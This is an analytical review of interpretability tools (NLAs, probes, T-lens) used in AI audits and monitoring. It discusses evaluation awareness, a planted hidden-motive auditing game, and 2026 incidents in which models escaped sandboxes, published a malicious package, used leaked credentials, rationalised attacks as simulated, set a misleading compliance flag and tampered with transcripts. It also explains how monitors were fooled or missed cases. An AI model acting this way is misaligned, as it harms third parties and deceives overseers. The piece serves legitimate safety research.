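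This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a weaker interpretation also fits. Adding the vector may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. In that case, steering would have the same effect whether the original activation held a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

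Intervention is still a much stricter test than agreement between tools, because a wrong description will often predict a change that doesn't happen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests a way to do it routinely with little effort. An auditor edits one clause of a description and rebuilds the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, a good reconstruction score isn't evidence for that clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the edit predicts.

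Two controls would make the results easier to trust. One is to steer with a vector of the same length from an unrelated edit, since any large change to the activations may alter an unstable answer. The other is to test removing the concept as well as adding it, because a model can respond to an added concept that it wasn't using before.

### Changing what the model should believe

The best way to check some claims is to change the model's situation. The main example is the claim that a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it represents that it is being tested. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it, and never suggested in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. But the NLA descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

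Nobody can look up what Opus really believed. But researchers can compare situations where the belief should be stronger or weaker, and check whether the NLA's readings change to match. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grading model then looked for descriptions that referred directly to a test or benchmark, and a single one was enough to flag the transcript. The results below combine figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it:

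| Transcripts | Flagged for evaluation awareness |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Both flagged internal sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

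Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless descriptions, and its errors were independent, then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of harmless transcripts with 50 descriptions each would have at least one false flag. Under 1% of real conversations were flagged, so false flags there must be far rarer than 3%. More importantly, the 97% measures only agreement about a description's content, and a description that people and the grader agree on could still be wrong about the model.

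The method also misses things. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If a suspicion showed up at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

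The researchers then tried to change the measurement in two ways. They computed a steering vector from the difference between a prompt that tells the model it is being tested and a matched prompt that doesn't. Steering towards awareness raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

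These rewrites may have been a fairly weak test, since a reworded prompt can still look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an automated auditor build its scenarios from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell audit transcripts from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Applying the NLA measure before and after a change that large would be more informative.

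The results are strong evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, but it is less clear that this is the belief "I am being tested". As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues, a representation of benchmark formatting, or of prompts that look artificial, would differ between the two in much the same way. The steering result is also somewhat circular. If researchers add the concept of testing to the activations and the NLA's output then mentions testing, this shows that the NLA can detect the concept, but not that the model had applied it to its own situation.

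Behaviour can help distinguish these possibilities. In the J-lens experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing directions for words like "fictional" led to more blackmail attempts. If those directions only recorded the prompt's formatting, it is not obvious why removing them would have this effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons. A rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that Opus was 26% sure it was being tested, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems as tests. Checking one more token in each transcript could raise the figure.

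### Planting a secret

None of these checks has a known right answer. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to have a secret, then ask an auditor to find it. They call this an auditing game.

The target in this game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford University paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and hide that it was doing so.

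The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just list the odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the response included chocolate, and ran the NLA on it. The NLA's output included descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

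This is the strongest of the four checks, because a plausible but wrong story fails it. It shows that an NLA can help an agent find a motive that the model is hiding. But the verbalizer was a copy of the target, so part of the secret may have come from the verbalizer's weights. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no easy way to tell that the layer was wrong.

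Reading activations wasn't always the best way to win. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake Oxford documents almost at once, so the NLA didn't raise their win rate. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly searched that instead, and the NLA raised their win rate.

### What an 85% failure rate means

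An auditor with an NLA still failed to find the motive at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing says very little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. After one audit that finds nothing, and even if audits never raise false alarms, the chance falls only to

> (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Running more audits should help. If each audit had an independent 15% chance of finding the motive, 15 audits would have about a 91% chance of finding it at least once. But they all use the same NLA at the same layer, so they may all miss the same things. A real auditor would also have to pick out the two or so correct reports from about 13 wrong ones without anything like the researchers' grading model, which had access to the secret.

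Pooling has worked to some extent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier study of the same game, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Those agents used different tools and could analyse data, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the NLA results.

The audits went slightly better than the failure rate suggests. An agent that failed might still have reported the chocolate and the missing medical advice, which would be enough to delay a release. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of such behaviours that agents found. When a model's reasoning can't be read, an NLA can therefore provide leads worth following up, but at these failure rates, an audit that finds nothing doesn't justify trusting the model.

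### Planted and natural behaviour

Even these success rates may not apply to secrets that a model picks up in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with tools in some models than in others. It was often among the hardest to find when they mixed it into a model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real problem might arise.

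They also trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones and so learn the quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the tools may partly be picking up the unnatural style of the text often used in direct training. All of these models have only about a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

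*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Its investigator agent audited models trained on synthetic documents more easily than those trained on demonstrations. The Haiku model in the auditing game learned about reward model biases from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

Planting can also make a secret harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two public collections of models with planted secrets and found that the training had often damaged them. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool that fails on a badly damaged model might do better on an undamaged one. A tool's score on a single planted secret therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and Szablewski and colleagues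 advise testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

The more serious concern is that natural behaviour may leave a different kind of trace from planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of strange natural behaviours and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 answer in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

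They then asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

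Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do well in auditing games. A planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the prompt, so they don't stand out in a description. A motive that a model developed in training might be about as easy to find as a planted secret if it shows up in unrelated conversations, but if it shows up only when the prompt makes it relevant, an auditor could easily mistake a description of it for a description of the prompt.

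The experiment didn't let agents change activations, since that would come close to running the test they were supposed to predict. Its finding that these readings are of little use therefore applies only to readings made without an intervention.

Researchers can also get known answers without planting anything, by creating a situation where a model misbehaves on its own. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because information was missing. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing value and didn't admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented text included phrases like "mock license records", and a judge looked for such signs that the model represented the text as false. When nothing was invented, the judge raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs, but tests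 like this are closer to what an auditor needs than tests for a planted preference for Italian food.

### What a reading should come with

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes that anyone who reports an NLA description should separate what the activation is about from what it supposedly does, and give the tool's known error rate. Extending this to other tools and to the problems above, a report of an activation reading should state:

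- which model, tool, layer and tokens the auditor used, how many other readings they looked at, and whether they chose what to look for beforehand;
- which claims concern the content of the activation and which concern its role in the model's behaviour, with any untested claim about its role marked as a hypothesis;
- how often the tool makes false claims that someone can check against the transcript, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that nobody can check;
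- what a capable model would conclude from the transcript alone;
- what the auditor changed to test the reading, how strongly, how often the predicted effect followed, and what a control change did;
- how often the tool finds known cases and raises false alarms on harmless ones, and how the developers of the known cases trained them.

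## Using activation readings in audits and live monitoring

Few readings will come with everything on that list, and some uses don't need it. Developers read activations in audits before release, in investigations after something has gone wrong, and in continuous monitoring. How much evidence a reading needs depends on what someone will do because of it. The more text developers have to cover, the fewer resources they can use on each reading.

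| Use | Text to cover | What a reading has to justify | If the reading is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit before release | Transcripts the auditors choose | Another experiment, or a search of the training data | Some wasted hours |
| Investigation after an incident | A few long transcripts | A claim about why the model acted | The wrong explanation, and perhaps the wrong fix |
| Live monitoring | Most or all traffic | Stopping a session or alerting a person | Interrupted work, and alarms that people learn to ignore |

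### Audits before release

Audits require the least accuracy from a reading, because an auditor can treat it as a lead to investigate. When Anthropic's researchers investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 was switching languages, NLA descriptions of one user as "really" a Russian speaker led them to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the descriptions in two simple ways. First, they replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne" to test whether the word had triggered the switch, and the model still answered in Russian. Second, they searched the descriptions for the names of languages in five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The right language consistently appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it.

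The descriptions only had to lead the researchers to the right part of the training data, where they could see the mistake for themselves. They didn't need to settle whether Opus really held a theory about its user. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would have lost some time searching.

In a case that is harder to settle, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the model used a macro (a stored set of instructions that software runs on command) but set a flag called "No_macro_used". The full output shows that the flag is false, but not why the model set it. The model may have made a careless mistake, or it may have meant to get past an automated check that reads only the flag.

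Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the same audit revealed unwritten reasoning about grading in transcripts from the model's training. This makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it for this flag. An auditor could test it by telling the model that a person, not a program, will check the code, then seeing whether the flag still appears.

An audit can also read a model's activations correctly and still underestimate how misaligned the model is. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these were transgressive. Anthropic rated the model's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 turned out to be responsible for the worst of the incidents described below, and Anthropic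 concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment that severe. The auditors had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Activation tools can only read what a model computes in the situations auditors test, so better tools alone wouldn't have made up for the missing exercise.

### What activations added to Anthropic's investigations

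Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model generally wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

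In July, Anthropic largely accepted those statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own words. Activation tools are meant to help answer questions like whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

The investigators used two of them, an NLA and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a body of text. If an activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt even when it expresses none. The main findings about Mythos 5, by method, were:

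| What the investigators did | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own | The copies judged 79% of outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions |
| Added evidence of realism just before it committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
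| Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Told it that nobody would read its answer about possible harm | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| Ran the NLA on 234 actions where the text called the environment simulated | 44 of them (19%) had descriptions suggesting that it was real |
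| Ran the T-lens on sentences that called the environment simulated | Words like "probably" were elevated at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in a matched control |

Most of the case against Mythos 5 comes from the experiments that changed the model's input. They show that it could recognise what the evidence was, and that raising its doubts did little to stop it. The activation readings also hint that doubt was already present during the original run, at tokens where the model expressed none.

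The T-lens and NLA results are only suggestive. The T-lens difference is about three tokens in a hundred. For the NLA count, the investigators sensibly excluded places where the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was real, but they give no comparison rate from exercises that really were simulated. An NLA might describe a payment page as "real" because it resembles real ones in the NLA's training text, regardless of how Mythos 5 interpreted the page.

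Anthropic also ran the NLA on the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 2,430 of these answers, Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. The NLA's readings of 103 of them (4%) showed a stable sign of rationalisation, meaning one that appeared on at least ten tokens of the answer in at least three of five repeated readings. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the NLA may simply have described the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

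A second model, an internal research model of about the same ability, gave a slightly better test. Asked whether it would go on if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, then carried on with the task anyway in 210 of them. Ten of the 210 had a stable sign of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That is the right comparison to make, but only 15 answers to this question could belong to it. At a rate of 10 in 210, one would expect to see no signs at all in 15 answers about half the time:

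> (1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

Anthropic describes the activation results for Mythos 5 as "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive". Despite the mistake in July, it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Investigators know many of the ways in which text can mislead, whereas the results from activations and from rerunning edited transcripts are sensitive to details of the set-up that nobody understands well yet.

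In another of the incidents, the investigators hardly needed activations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real company's website, but attacked it anyway because it assumed the site was part of the exercise. When the investigators reran the transcript with a banner forbidding access, the share of runs in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator brought it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model's beliefs about what it was allowed to do explain its behaviour well enough.

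### Investigations without activations

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the model's behaviour for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They built simulated replicas of the test, studied the model's actions and written reasoning, and asked it questions. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. An outside investigator can establish such a contradiction between a model's actions and its answers without access to its internals.

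The investigation of the year's best-known incident also relied on text. In July 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR couldn't query the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found that neither mentions activations or interpretability.

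The transcripts were also not fully reliable. The agents had looked into ways to edit them, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful tampering.

Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because no one had read it. The practical lesson is mostly that developers need to keep records. Saving every activation is impractical, since a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B produces more than a megabyte of activations per token. But investigators can recompute them later if they have the weights and the exact text. So developers need to keep the weights, including those of research models they never meant to release, and log the text where the model can't edit it. If an agent has altered its transcript, rerunning the network on that transcript gives the activations for the altered text.

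### The cost of reading every token

An investigator can afford to read slowly. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether its internet was real. If an NLA writes 300 tokens per activation, describing each of those tokens once at one layer takes 15 million tokens, and repeating each reading five times takes 75 million. That is a reasonable expense for a serious incident. For everyday traffic, even a short transcript is a problem:

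> 1,000 activations × 300 tokens = 300,000 tokens

The monitor would generate 300 times as much text as it monitored. Each of its tokens takes about as much compute to generate as one of the model's own, because the verbalizer is a copy of that model. Reading a second layer would double the monitor's compute.

A probe needs almost nothing by comparison. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a description of one activation from a 27-billion-parameter model takes

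> 2 × 27 billion × 300 ≈ 16 trillion operations

Running a probe on every layer of such a model takes a few hundred thousand operations per token, tens of millions of times fewer than running a verbalizer. Detectors that need little compute therefore have to do the screening, with verbalizers run only on what the detectors flag.

Suppose a developer has a million transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. A probe flags 1% of them, and an NLA describes the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each flagged transcript:

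> without screening: 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 300 = 300 billion tokens
>
> with screening: 10,000 × 20 × 300 = 60 million tokens

Screening cuts the work by a factor of 5,000, to about 6% of the length of the traffic. It also uses each tool for what it does well. A probe's score doesn't show what caused an alarm, but a verbalizer may help a reviewer see whether an alarm for deception came from the model planning to deceive or from text about deception, such as a spy novel. An invented detail in the verbalizer's description does limited harm if the reviewer then goes back to the transcript.

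The weakness of any such arrangement is that anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. Anthropic had this problem with text when it searched transcripts for its own incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs believed to have had possible internet access, but missed a set of runs that also had it, including the one behind the fourth incident. A second search started with a simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, just under 2% of the total.

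A developer can partly compensate by having the verbalizer read randomly chosen transcripts. Reading 100 of them in full would take 30 million tokens. But if one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing a bad one, so random sampling will mostly find common problems that nobody thought to build a probe for.

### Replaying the incidents through the monitors

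Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of its incidents. One monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to review transcripts after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation led the monitor to treat those actions as having no real consequences. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

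So a readable chain of thought can make a monitor worse, though it can also be essential. With the internal research model, the monitor would have raised an alarm, but probably only because the model's written reasoning identified harm that wasn't obvious from its actions alone. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, which would double the cost, and investigate cases where the results differ.

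The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, which use activation probes, would have blocked all three incidents. Even on probe scores for the models' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. But many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was doing the exercise as intended. The classifiers detect hacking, which is the assigned work in a hacking exercise, so Anthropic leaves them off in such tests because they would flag too much. An overseer of these tests needs a detector for *unauthorised* hacking, which is much harder to label and train for.

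### What Anthropic runs, and what it has put aside

In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that the company now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The monitors are meant to catch misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and the team wants to catch it as it happens, in both training and deployment. The tools need a lot of compute, at 300 tokens per activation, so the monitors presumably read only some activations.

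The team does not think NLAs are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence, which fits how often they invent details and how often agents equipped with one lost the auditing game. An extra monitor is worth having if it catches some cases that the others miss, even if nobody knows how many. But a developer who depends on a monitor to justify running a dangerous model has to know how often it fails. Training a model against its monitors can also make their readings less trustworthy.

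For most of its history, the team mainly aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. That has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but it studies them at several levels of abstraction instead of looking only at their smallest parts.

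Lindsey's other reason is the demand for activation readings. Models are leaving more of their reasoning unwritten. They have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company has to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The demand for activation readings is well beyond what the tools can do. In the language-switching case, a reading led people to a cause in the training data that they could confirm. But Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its best evidence came from comparing training runs. A version trained with more exercises that reward a model for accepting failure and respecting limits averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving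 out early versions of those exercises a mistake.

### What OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's public case for its monitoring still rests mainly on written reasoning. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, which Henry quotes, OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and "paged our security team more than a day before" the break-in. If that estimate is right, reading the text would have been enough in this case, and the failure was that the monitor wasn't running. The estimate is less reassuring about Astra, and OpenAI is already looking into alternatives, including activation monitoring.

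The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, a developer could monitor neurons directly. But someone would still have to label them, decide which patterns should raise an alarm, and measure how often those alarms were wrong. Results on how well people can describe neurons don't provide that error rate.

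### Will activation monitoring be ready in time?

In 2025, Amodei wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models reach an overwhelming level of power. Progress over the past year lends this hope some support. Anthropic published its NLA method in May 2026, used it in September to investigate real incidents, and by December was running monitors based on such tools. A useful monitor also requires much less than the full understanding Amodei had in mind. Henry adds that a model that behaves well only when watched can pass a behavioural test, but it isn't obvious that it could also avoid detection when its computation is read.

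UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's update, is more cautious. It describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those involving large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The incidents of 2026 fit that description, and the activation evidence from them was weak. Written reasoning can also lose much of its value within a single model generation, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

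Current evidence better supports the cautious view. Anthropic began using activation tools quickly, but measuring their errors is slower because it requires cases where the right answer is known. Readable reasoning is one of the few sources of such cases. While models still write down some of their suspicions and plans, a developer can hide the text from an activation monitor and check how often the monitor detects what the model wrote. This would measure the monitor's performance on natural behaviour in a current model, though not how well it finds thoughts the model leaves out, which may look different inside the network. Developers can only collect this evidence while the text still reveals some of the model's reasoning.
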